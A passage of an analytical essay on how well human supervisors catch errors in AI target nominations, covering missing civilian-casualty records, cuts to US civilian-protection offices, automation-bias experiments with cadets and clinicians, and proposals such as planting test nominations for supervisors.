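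The same lack of data undermines the claim that Maven protects civilians, which a Palantir spokesperson repeated in response to the investigation. The claim may be true of the current system. According to Manson, the earliest models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent, and the software has presumably improved a lot since. To show that Maven protects civilians, the military would need records of which strikes used it and whom each strike killed.

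The second record looks incomplete for Somalia. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts between 91 and 167 civilian deaths in 37 incidents that US forces have confirmed or at least two credible sources reported. US forces have confirmed five deaths, in five incidents. Airwars relies on local reports and its count may include some fighters, but even its lowest figure is about 18 times the official one.

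Africa Command now releases less information about its strikes in Somalia than it used to. The Nation noted that for years the command's press releases on Somalia repeated nearly the same sentence, "it is assessed no civilians were injured or killed". *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. It carried out at least 104 strikes there in the first eleven months of 2026. Its officers may still receive internal assessments, but outsiders can no longer compare even the command's conclusions with local reports.

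### What happened to the American offices

The United States had started to build a system to find such errors and share the lessons. A 2022 action plan set out 133 steps, including a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, assessment cells in the regional commands and a shared database of incidents. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four.

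That month, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed abolishing the center or cutting it heavily. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the work stopped anyway. The Army ended funding for the database, which was due to open on 1 October 2025. The steering committee did not meet after December 2024. By the deadline at the end of September 2025, the department had not fully completed any of the plan's objectives.

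The department had never finished building a working feedback loop, even before the cuts. Users who tested the database had found it unusable. Only a few commands had practised using their assessment cells, and the Joint Staff had set no minimum standards for the cells' work, such as a list of questions that every assessment should answer. It had also not defined how certain an officer must be to identify a target, though it argued that the plan did not require this. In 2024, Congress's auditors recommended that the department set goals for measuring the plan's results, but the department declined.

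The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the center went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Central Command, which ran the war against Iran, went from ten specialists to one. In May 2026, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation arising from 13,629 munitions, and that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran by July. Officials told The Intercept that the center's remaining staff could not investigate the Minab strike.

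Elbridge Colby, the department's policy chief, told the inspectors that the department still complied with the law because the center had full-time staff, and he saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff said it already shared lessons, including training on cognitive bias. But the commanders who would use those lessons seem to have valued the programme. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that all the top commanders Hegseth polled in 2025 wanted to keep it intact, and that by August 2026 the department was considering a partial restoration. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, part of an effort it had co-founded.

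The center has meanwhile used Maven to develop a tool that gives commands a fuller picture of the civilians in an area. It also built a prototype AI assistant that cut the time needed to produce assessments of civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Such tools could give a supervisor better cues before a strike, but they don't show who died in previous strikes.

### Missile defence and drone crews

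Some supervisors find out quickly and clearly whether a nomination was right. When a battery fires at an incoming missile, the crew usually learns within seconds whether the missile was stopped or got through. Crews can also learn whether they were right to hold fire, since a real missile they let pass hits something and a harmless aircraft lands at its airport. Mistakes about identity come to light because somebody notices that an aircraft is missing, as happened with the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 and, after almost eight hours, with Iran Air Flight 655.

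Missile crews can learn more about what they fired at than about whether they destroyed it, while the reverse is true of a strike on a building. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that its Patriot batteries had stopped most of the Scud missiles they engaged. It later lowered its estimates, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued from video recordings that the Patriots had destroyed almost none. Hardly anyone disputed that the incoming objects were Scuds.

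Crews also need enough cases to learn from. A battery may go years without facing a real attack, and the one that hit the Tornado had been at war for three days. A crew bombarded every night gets far more practice, but nearly all of it is with real missiles. It learns what an attack looks like but sees few friendly aircraft that resemble one, so it could still misjudge them.

Ukrainian drone crews see their results more directly. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by live video almost until impact, and a second drone often films what happens next. Under a government scheme, units earn points for hits they can prove with video and exchange the points for equipment, so other people check the footage too. This is close to ideal feedback for steering, timing and choosing where to hit a vehicle.

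The video can also correct mistakes about what an object was. A plywood dummy of a howitzer breaks apart when hit, while a real tank often burns or its ammunition explodes. A pilot who has watched a few dozen decoys break up may learn to spot the next one before the strike, especially if colleagues review the earlier footage for missed signs.

Video is much less informative about people. It may show a uniform or a rifle in the last second before impact, which is usually enough to identify a soldier on a stretch of front that civilians have left. But nearly everyone there is a soldier, so a pilot would be right almost every time even without being able to tell soldiers from civilians. If the same pilot moved to a town where people still lived, hundreds of confirmed hits would have made the pilot confident but given little practice at telling them apart. The points scheme also rewards hits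 but not holding fire, so a pilot who correctly spares a farmer has no video to submit.

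## Do people catch a machine's errors when they decide quickly?

Armies rarely find out which approvals were wrong, so their records can't show how well supervisors check nominations. Experimenters know the right answers, so they can count how often people accept a wrong one. Much of their work is about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Some have found the opposite, *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment.

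### Soldiers and cadets

The largest military experiment points to aversion to AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias.

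This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence that they catch its errors, because people can approve fewer of the software's nominations without getting better at telling sound ones from false ones. The participants may also have trusted the human officers too much. According to a reader who summarised the paper in the comments on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), vengeful participants, men and political conservatives approved more strikes, though none of those traits affects whether a target is lawful.

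In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) counted errors in a timed aircraft identification task. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the wing taper, the wing tips and the tail. They practised on five pictures with immediate feedback and no time limit, then judged ten more with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, they saw an identification attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public who had done the same task in 2022.

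In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to answer the question, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. These rates appear to include all the rounds with AI advice, even those where the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

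Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, which they interpret as aversion. That figure is probably too high, because they counted people as following the advice only if they changed their answer. The calculation uses 516 rounds, roughly all the easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice even when they were right from the start and the AI agreed with them. There would be many such cases, since cadets got 77 percent right in practice.

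Their historical example of aversion also contains an error. They write that the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The crew did overlook good altitude data, but Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner.

In a third military experiment, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets in 2024. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in the role of a gunner protecting colleagues, who may shoot an approaching stranger only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels that imitated vision software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how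 often cadets decided correctly.

The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may be why the cadets ignored them. The cadets also made many mistakes unaided. In one set of clips, they did much worse when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, which means they shot people they should have spared. With 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of the labels.

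### A machine that disagreed at random

An earlier experiment gave a far more alarming result. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of eight aerial images, each for about two-thirds of a second and each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said from memory which mark it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They had unlimited time to answer, but nobody told them whether they were right.

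The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but after the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, barely better than chance.

Those figures imply that people gave up about 53 percent of their right answers and about 72 percent of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were guessing, but most of their first answers were right, so the robot still did more harm than good.

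Holbrook and colleagues didn't intend the task to model real target identification. Their participants could no longer see the image when the machine gave its answer, whereas the West Point cadets still had a picture they knew how to read. A supervisor looking at clear video of a vehicle is in a position like the cadets'. A supervisor who sees only a name and a score can't check the machine's answer against anything, and has even less to go on than Holbrook's participants, who at least had a memory of the image.

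### Whether experience protects

Radiologists followed wrong suggestions even with the evidence in front of them. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, the first 10 suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

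The table shows how often the readers departed from a correct suggestion and how often they gave the right category despite a wrong one. The last column combines the two rates for a set in which 70 percent of the suggestions were right, as in the 40.

| Readers | Departed from a correct suggestion | Gave the right category despite a wrong suggestion | Right overall, with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
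| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers did about as badly as the supervisor in the earlier example, who refuses sound and false nominations at the same rate. If very experienced readers judged nominations as accurately as they judged these cases, and 10 percent of the nominations were false, about 7 percent of those they approved would be false.

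The machine alone would have been right 70 percent of the time, which is better than the two less experienced groups and equal to the best one. That comparison depends on the machine's error rate, which the researchers chose. A more accurate machine would leave people less room to improve on it, and they would still overrule some of its correct answers. But in planned strikes, where wrongly refusing a target does little harm, a supervisor who lowers overall accuracy can still be useful if they stop enough false nominations.

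The very experienced group had only five members, according to RSNA, the radiology society that published the study. Very experienced readers did better in a smaller experiment. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which were false. With false marks, the number of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30 among inexperienced readers and from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 19 among very experienced readers, so they successfully overruled the machine.

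Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may explain the cadets' resistance to wrong advice. But in their statistical model, neither background in AI nor scores in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice. The experiment doesn't show why the cadets were better at resisting it. The medical results fit the idea that skill at the task itself protects people. Kahneman and Klein would expect this, since the readers had learned from real scans what a harmless one looks like.

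### Whether more time helps

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of a time limit. They asked 28 pathology staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with a real AI program's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The program was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

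| | Average error, no countdown | Average error, 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Experts with the program | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

Hurried experts with the program were therefore more accurate than unhurried experts without it. This is the best evidence here for giving machine advice to people who must decide fast.

The program's advice improved the experts' average estimate, but it clearly didn't improve the decisions that depended on those estimates in the same way. A certain DNA test needs a sample with about 25 percent tumour cells. In 38 of 560 assessments (7 percent), the advice moved an expert's estimate from the right side of that threshold to the wrong side, and in 29 it did the reverse. The difference could be chance. Approving a strike is also a yes-or-no decision, so a better average score wouldn't show that supervisors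 were making better decisions.

There were 19 of these harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown made them larger, with an average error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. The experts also moved further towards the program's estimate under the countdown.

Earlier research found mixed effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less. For *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues ran two studies with online workers. They first varied the time allowed, then used the results to design a way of allocating it. They treat time as a resource people use to move away from the machine's answer. According to Rosbach and colleagues, participants predicting students' performance moved away from the machine's answer less when time was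 short, and those who knew the subject moved away more easily.

More time seems to help people who have something to examine and know how to examine it. Holbrook's participants had no deadline for their answers, but their accuracy still fell sharply. At Minab, extra time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to find a newer image.

### Whether a first impression helps

Forming a view before seeing the advice doesn't by itself protect people from a machine's errors. The West Point cadets formed a view first and followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time. Holbrook's participants did too, but they abandoned their view most of the time when the robot disagreed.

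Confidence made some difference. Holbrook's participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had initially rated their confidence at an average of 66 on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who gave it up had averaged 49. People keep a first impression when they have grounds for it, so an officer forced to record a guess about an unfamiliar name would probably drop it as soon as the software contradicted it.

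Neither experiment can measure the effect of order, because all participants answered first. The closest comparison is the skin-disease experiment, in which reading a list of signs first hurt experienced doctors and helped trainees. That suggests looking first suits people who already have the skill and may even be a disadvantage for novices, who don't know where to look.

### Trust without feedback

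People who get no feedback are poor at noticing that an adviser is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. For the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

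In the experiments with feedback, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. They went along with the assistant 67 percent of the time if it had always been right and 21 percent of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, they went along with the always-wrong assistant 48 percent of the time and the always-right one 38 percent. Seeing a few errors corrected made people sceptical, but without corrections they couldn't tell the two assistants apart.

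One-line hints persuaded Jones's participants much less than conversations did, which is somewhat reassuring about target nominations that consist of a label and a score with no supporting argument. But participants trusted AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time in the experiment that compared them, whereas Shereshevsky's military personnel trusted human advisers more. This may be because Jones's students were answering puzzles, while the military personnel were deciding whether to kill.

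People who get no feedback on a machine's accuracy tend to decide whether to trust it by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, had online workers predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet their date again. Each worker made a prediction, saw a model's and then gave a final answer. The first 20 cases were ones people felt sure about, and the model agreed with the majority's view in 40, 70 or 100 percent of them. In the next ten cases, the level of agreement on the first 20 significantly affected how much people relied on the model.

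In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants how accurate the model had been. Agreement with the model then no longer affected how much they relied on it. Agreement is a reasonable guide to accuracy when the person and the machine judge independently, but it misleads when they share a mistake. Supervisors who work from the same outdated database as the software could therefore come to trust the software more because it shares their errors.

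### Why people accept wrong output

One mechanism is anchoring, which Kahneman and Klein illustrated with car prices. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the experts' final estimates weighted their own earlier estimate at 0.55 and the program's at 0.44. An expert who first estimated 20 percent tumour cells and then saw the program's estimate of 40 would end up near 30, across the 25 percent line. Moving about halfway towards an adviser's estimate is sensible if the adviser is as good as you and judges independently. But the experts also moved towards the program's estimate when it was bad, although less far.

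People also look for less evidence once a machine has given them an answer. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term automation bias in aviation research, described people using automated output as a substitute for vigilant searching. This bias can lead people to act on a false recommendation or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. Any Central Command staff who assumed the data were current because Maven gave no warning would have made the second kind of error.

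A reliable machine makes this worse, because checking it seldom reveals an error. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more errors of this type with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row before the wrong ones began. RSNA reports that they also read faster as the session went on, though practice alone could explain that.

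The third mechanism is shifted responsibility. Dobos and colleagues describe *moral buffering*, in which people who follow a machine feel less personally to blame for a terrible result because they can share the blame with the system or whoever authorised it. Their own experiment doesn't support the idea, because they saw no sign of people relying on the labels.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* offers some support. It reports an experiment in which trainee radiologists saw breast images along with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was sometimes wrong. When they had categorised the image correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate 19.4 percent of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in 4.3 percent of evaluations. The researchers interpret this as trainees delegating responsibility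 for the decision, although some may have thought the estimate contained information that the image didn't.

The equivalent in targeting would be an analyst who sees a farm truck and still approves the strike because the system rates it highly as a target. The analyst has recognised the truck correctly, so better recognition training wouldn't prevent the error.

### Students, clinicians and supervisors

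Studies of students and online workers can show how people in general treat advice, but not what an expert would notice, because these participants have no skill at the task. Cadets are closer to experts, but the West Point volunteers were about 23 on average, had not yet served as officers and took part for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues call for the same experiment with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers.

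Experienced clinicians are the best stand-ins for analysts who identify objects. They read images for a living, their mistakes can kill, and they sometimes learn how a case turned out. Their results should apply fairly well to deciding whether a shape is a launcher, but they apply poorly to judging who a person is from phone records, where there may be no cue to learn.

The experiments also presented many errors in a short session. Dratsch's radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions out of 40, and half of the advice to the cadets was wrong. A supervisor may review hundreds of nominations, most of them sound. If reliable machines make people less watchful, the experiments probably understate how many errors a tired supervisor would miss. Participants who know they are being tested may also look harder than usual, or be more reluctant to approve a strike than they would be in a war.

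The Israeli personnel are the closest match to real supervisors, and their reluctance conflicts with the testimony about Lavender. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post article, think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think errors instead reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. Either way, pressure from above could explain some of the conflict. Shereshevsky's participants could refuse a strike without holding up a commander's campaign. According to Abraham's sources, officers in Gaza had sweeping approval to adopt the machine's lists without checking them, and an officer who follows such a policy may have no bias towards machines.

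## Can training and procedure give supervisors reliable intuition?

Training can help officers who are free to refuse nominations but can't tell which ones to refuse. If officers approve false nominations because a commander's policy requires it, the policy has to change. To develop reliable intuition, officers need valid cues and quick feedback. War provides little of either, so an army would have to create them. Feedback is easier to create, because whoever writes a practice case knows the correct answer. But practice can't supply cues that are missing from the screen. If the screen shows only a name and a score, a supervisor could study thousands of corrected examples and learn almost nothing.

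### The Navy's programme

After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the US Navy ran a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress for about nine years. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, measured crews' performance before anyone tried to improve it. They put ten teams through Persian Gulf scenarios in a simulator, and observers counted 148 errors. In 33 of these the team lost its grasp of the overall situation, and in 21 nobody acted on something a teammate had reported.

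The researchers ended every scenario with the suspicious aircraft flying away because many real encounters end that way, with a pilot who only wanted to watch or harass the ship. With that ending, no decision turned out right or wrong, so they scored the steps leading up to it, which was also hard. A captain can test an aircraft's intent by turning the ship and watching whether the aircraft follows, but only one team did this, and the researchers didn't think they could fairly mark the others down. An instructor who wants to give clear feedback has to settle what the aircraft was, which makes the exercise less like a real encounter.

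Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, trained officers to look for ways their first impression could be wrong. One exercise used a real incident in which two Iranian fighters flew widening circles around their airfield in daylight and locked their fire-control radar on a US cruiser whenever they pointed towards it. The natural conclusion was that the fighters were harmless, because an attacker would not behave so openly. The instructor told the class that an infallible crystal ball had shown the aircraft to be hostile, and asked how that could be. When someone suggested that they might be carrying long-range missiles, the instructor ruled that out and asked for another explanation. The instructor then declared the aircraft harmless, and the class had to explain why they had locked their radar on the cruiser. After about half an hour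 of this practice, trainees started looking for exceptions without being prompted.

The exercise makes people keep looking for explanations after the first few, which might have helped the Israeli general over Sinai.

To test the training, Cohen and his co-workers gave it to 40 naval officers and gave 20 others an unrelated lecture. They then tested 35 officers from several services before and after a longer course. In each study, the training improved the officers' assessments in only one of two simulated scenarios.

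| Study | Scenario with an effect: agreement with the expert | Other scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 60 officers, 90 minutes of training | 77% with training, 43% without | No change |
| 35 officers, two training sessions, no control group | 81% after, 60% before | No change |

In the first study, the approaching aircraft might have been on a search and rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Untrained officers were more likely than trained officers to call it hostile. Supervisors need this kind of improvement, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest. The expert was the retired naval officer who had written the scenarios, so the scores measure agreement with him. The researchers also stopped the simulation three times and gave officers booklets asking them to list conflicting evidence and alternative explanations. The study therefore shows that officers can do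 this when prompted during a pause, but not whether they would do it unprompted with an aircraft closing on the ship.

The training also assumed that students could already recognise ordinary situations and taught them to check what they recognised, so it improved their deliberation more than their intuition.

The programme's display for commanders helped teams pick out critical contacts early in a scenario, but Morrison and colleagues report that teams without it had caught up by the end. An independent panel of five experts had decided which contacts were critical. The display therefore saved time, which is valuable when missiles are coming. However, the measured gains were in noticing and answering threats, while a supervisor more often needs to recognise that something is not a threat.

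Officers mostly used the parts of the display they could read at a glance. They looked less at the panel listing evidence for and against the computer's assessment, though they said it helped when data conflicted and they had time. The Navy's designers had built that panel to prevent attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but hurried people are the least likely to read it.

Late in the programme, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out a plan in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* to test the training and the display together. After each exercise, the team would replay it on the display, pause at the difficult moments and compare their view with the true situation. Klein's fire commanders got that kind of correction from the fire itself. The paper gives no results.

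### False nominations planted in the queue

Airport security has the same problem as targeting, because a screener may work for years without seeing a bomb. Many airports therefore project stored X-ray images of guns, knives and explosives onto the images of real bags. When the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether it had planted the item. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that also appears when the screener misses a planted item.

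An army could plant false nominations among the real ones in the same way. After the supervisor approved or refused each nomination, the screen would reveal whether it was planted, and the software would block the planted ones from reaching a weapon. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar exercise for any organisation whose staff take advice from AI, with doctors as its example.

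There is good evidence that such tests measure a real skill. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The airport also sent people through with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50 percent better odds of catching the real items. But scores on planted images overstated how well screeners did on real items, because the real items were harder to find.

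Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. The system recorded how many ordinary bags screeners stopped, but many of those held a large bottle of water or a laptop that should have been out. An army could avoid this problem by planting sound nominations as well as false ones. It would then know how often a supervisor refuses each kind, which nobody can work out from strike records.

*EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. A supervisor with those rates, working through 1,000 nominations of which 100 are false, would approve 866, and 56 of those would be false. Errors would make up about 6.5 percent of the approved nominations, down from 10 percent of the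 original ones. The experts also tended not to change their own ratings after noticing that the AI's were wrong, so a test for supervisors should count the nominations they refuse, not the ones they merely doubt.

Planted tests can also do harm. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who flags a bag and learns that the system planted nothing may conclude that the bag is safe. A supervisor who questions a nomination and learns that it was not a test could likewise conclude that the nomination is sound, putting a real person at risk. The supervisor would still have to check the nomination. Planted targets would be dangerous during a missile attack, so crews would have to practise on quiet shifts.

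### How many planted errors a supervisor needs

Suppose nominations go wrong in five ways: the software misreads an object, the data are out of date, the file mixes up two people, the estimate of civilians is wrong, or the software has a fault. If planted cases make up a share *s* of the queue, a supervisor who needs to see each type *k* times has to review 5*k*/*s* nominations. The airport planted images in 2.9 percent of bags, and at that rate the supervisor would have to review about 172 nominations to see each type once.

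| Examples of each error type | Planted nominations | Total reviewed at 2.9% | Total reviewed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1,700 | 500 |
| 50 | 250 | 8,600 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 500 | 17,200 | 5,000 |

At 100 reviews a shift, a supervisor would need 86 shifts to see 50 examples of each type at the airport's rate, and 25 shifts at the higher rate. That is slow but feasible. The supervisor in the earlier example, who hears of 2 errors per 1,000 approvals, would need 125,000 approvals to hear of the same total, 250.

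Nobody has established how many training examples a supervisor needs. A handful might be enough to learn to spot a burned-out launcher, but no number would teach anyone to tell from a score that a phone has passed to someone else. Measuring the skill also takes many examples. Buser and colleagues found that roughly 100 planted images per screener gave scores good enough to compare people, but that judging an individual fairly took more. With only ten examples of one error type, a supervisor who actually catches 60 percent of such errors could easily score anywhere from 30 to 90 percent.

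It is also unclear how much planted errors teach. At the airport, detection of planted images improved over the four years, but the screeners may have learned to recognize those images. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied students who searched for a letter T among Ls. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and only a tenth of the ordinary displays contained one. Adding 50 planted displays to 250 ordinary ones helped students find the rare targets in the ordinary displays. The researchers attribute this to the targets seeming more common, not to the feedback alone. Planted errors might therefore keep supervisors alert without improving their skill. That alertness is useful when most nominations are sound, but it disappears if the planting stops.

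### Procedures at the moment of approval

Some remedies change the order of the work rather than the supervisor's skill, such as having supervisors record a view before seeing the machine's. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI answers in science, begins by establishing the answer independently. The West Point cadets answered first and still followed some wrong advice. But an army could also score the recorded views against planted cases to learn which supervisors add anything to the software.

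Looking independently also takes up most of the time the software saved. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that most people asked to oversee an AI that graded tests began by grading every test themselves. Others wanted to concentrate on the cases where they expected the AI to do badly, which is quicker but depends on knowing where it does badly.

Another procedure is to show the supervisor a rival explanation beside the label. A nomination marked "rocket launcher" could come with "truck carrying drainpipes" and a list of what would distinguish the two. The crystal-ball exercise suggests that officers can use such prompts, and the most useful ones would suggest something to check. "This building may have changed use since the last image" is more useful than another interpretation of an old image. But people shown a rival explanation may dismiss it because the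 software is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to give useful help to people judging an AI they know is right most of the time.

A delay alone is a poor substitute for training. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people wait before answering did not stop them from missing rare targets.

The third procedure sends unfamiliar cases to slower review. Cohen and his colleagues taught officers to use a "quick test" and think longer when there was time to delay, the situation was uncertain or new, and a mistake would have serious consequences. Experienced officers were better at finding the extra time. Novices were ready to shoot once an aircraft was within the stated range of its own missiles, while veterans asked at what range this enemy had actually fired before.

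Delaying a planned strike is nearly always acceptable, and a mistake is always serious. Under the quick test, a supervisor may therefore approve one quickly only if the case is both familiar and clear, and a name with a score is neither familiar nor clear. Under the same test, a supervisor facing an incoming missile should act immediately.

Someone still has to notice that a case is unfamiliar before it can go to slow review. Software can flag an image unlike those it was trained on, but a school that a database has listed for years as part of a naval base looks ordinary. Slow review also needs staff. If a fifth of 1,000 daily nominations needed half an hour each, reviewing them would take 100 hours, or about 12 analysts' shifts. Without those analysts, the backlog will grow until someone starts rushing the reviews.

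### When the errors change

Planted errors can only copy failures that people already know about. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, students searched for two letters, and when every planted target was one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Searching for letters is very different from reviewing houses as targets, but there is no obvious reason why officers would generalise better than students. Practice at spotting misread trucks probably wouldn't prepare a supervisor to spot mixed-up phone records.

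A software update can leave supervisors worse off than if they had learned nothing. Suppose supervisors have learned that the classifier mistakes irrigation equipment for launchers at dusk. Engineers fix that fault, but the new version makes a different mistake with fuel tankers. The supervisors now distrust sound nominations and trust false ones. If an army updated its software every three months, a supervisor on the 86-shift schedule would have seen enough examples to learn one version's mistakes at about the time the next version replaced it.

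One reason to train supervisors mainly on objects and places is that this knowledge is more likely to remain useful after an update than knowledge of the machine. A supervisor who can tell a launcher from an irrigation rig can still do so after any number of new versions. An army could also run a stock of verified cases through each new version before release and plant the ones it gets wrong among the nominations supervisors review. An update that cuts false nominations from 10 percent to 1 percent makes supervisors more likely to miss the remaining ones, because they are rarer.

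Enemies also change the cues on purpose, so an army would have to keep replacing its planted cases. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its planted images each year, and smugglers face much less pressure to adapt than soldiers under bombardment.

### Judgment before the battle

In the Modern War Institute essay, Santoro proposes moving human judgment away from individual nominations. The armed forces would decide beforehand how to weigh missed threats against harm to civilians and build that decision into the software. Operators would step in only when the system as a whole went wrong, for example if strikes drifted from the expected pattern. He thinks settled policy matters most in new and confusing situations, because a person's intuition is most likely to fail there.

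He is right about the trade-off itself. How many wrongful deaths to risk for one more destroyed launcher is a policy question. Tired officers will answer it differently from one another, while a fixed threshold applies the same answer to everybody.

The monitoring is harder than he suggests. Operators can see when the number of nominated launchers doubles, but if they learn of only 2 errors in 100, the share of false nominations could double without anyone noticing for months. Supervisors can't tell whether their own judgment is improving for the same reason. Planted and verified cases would help with this too, since engineers could run them through the software every day.

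*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which is about software agents, not weapons, adds that testing before release can't reveal every way a flexible system might fail, so people have to assess it while it runs. Santoro accepts that people should watch the system in operation, but not that they should be the main safeguard on each decision.

Gerras and Hill (2024), of the US Army War College, challenge the belief that human intuition will always beat a machine's. The editors of War Room, which published their essay, summarise them as arguing that military AI is poised to surpass even the most experienced commanders, but Gerras and Hill conclude more cautiously that the human advantage is a theory to test. They point out that wars seldom offer predictable conditions, repeated practice or clear feedback, and that a commander may die from a mistake before learning from it, while a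 machine survives its errors.

They are right about the conditions, and their argument is a good reason to distrust a commander's gut feeling. But the machine doesn't necessarily learn either. A program survives a strike on the wrong house, but it improves only if somebody records the mistake, and records that don't correct supervisors wouldn't correct the program. Machines do have an advantage in simulation because they can practise millions of times, but the same doubt remains about whether the simulated enemy behaves like the real one.

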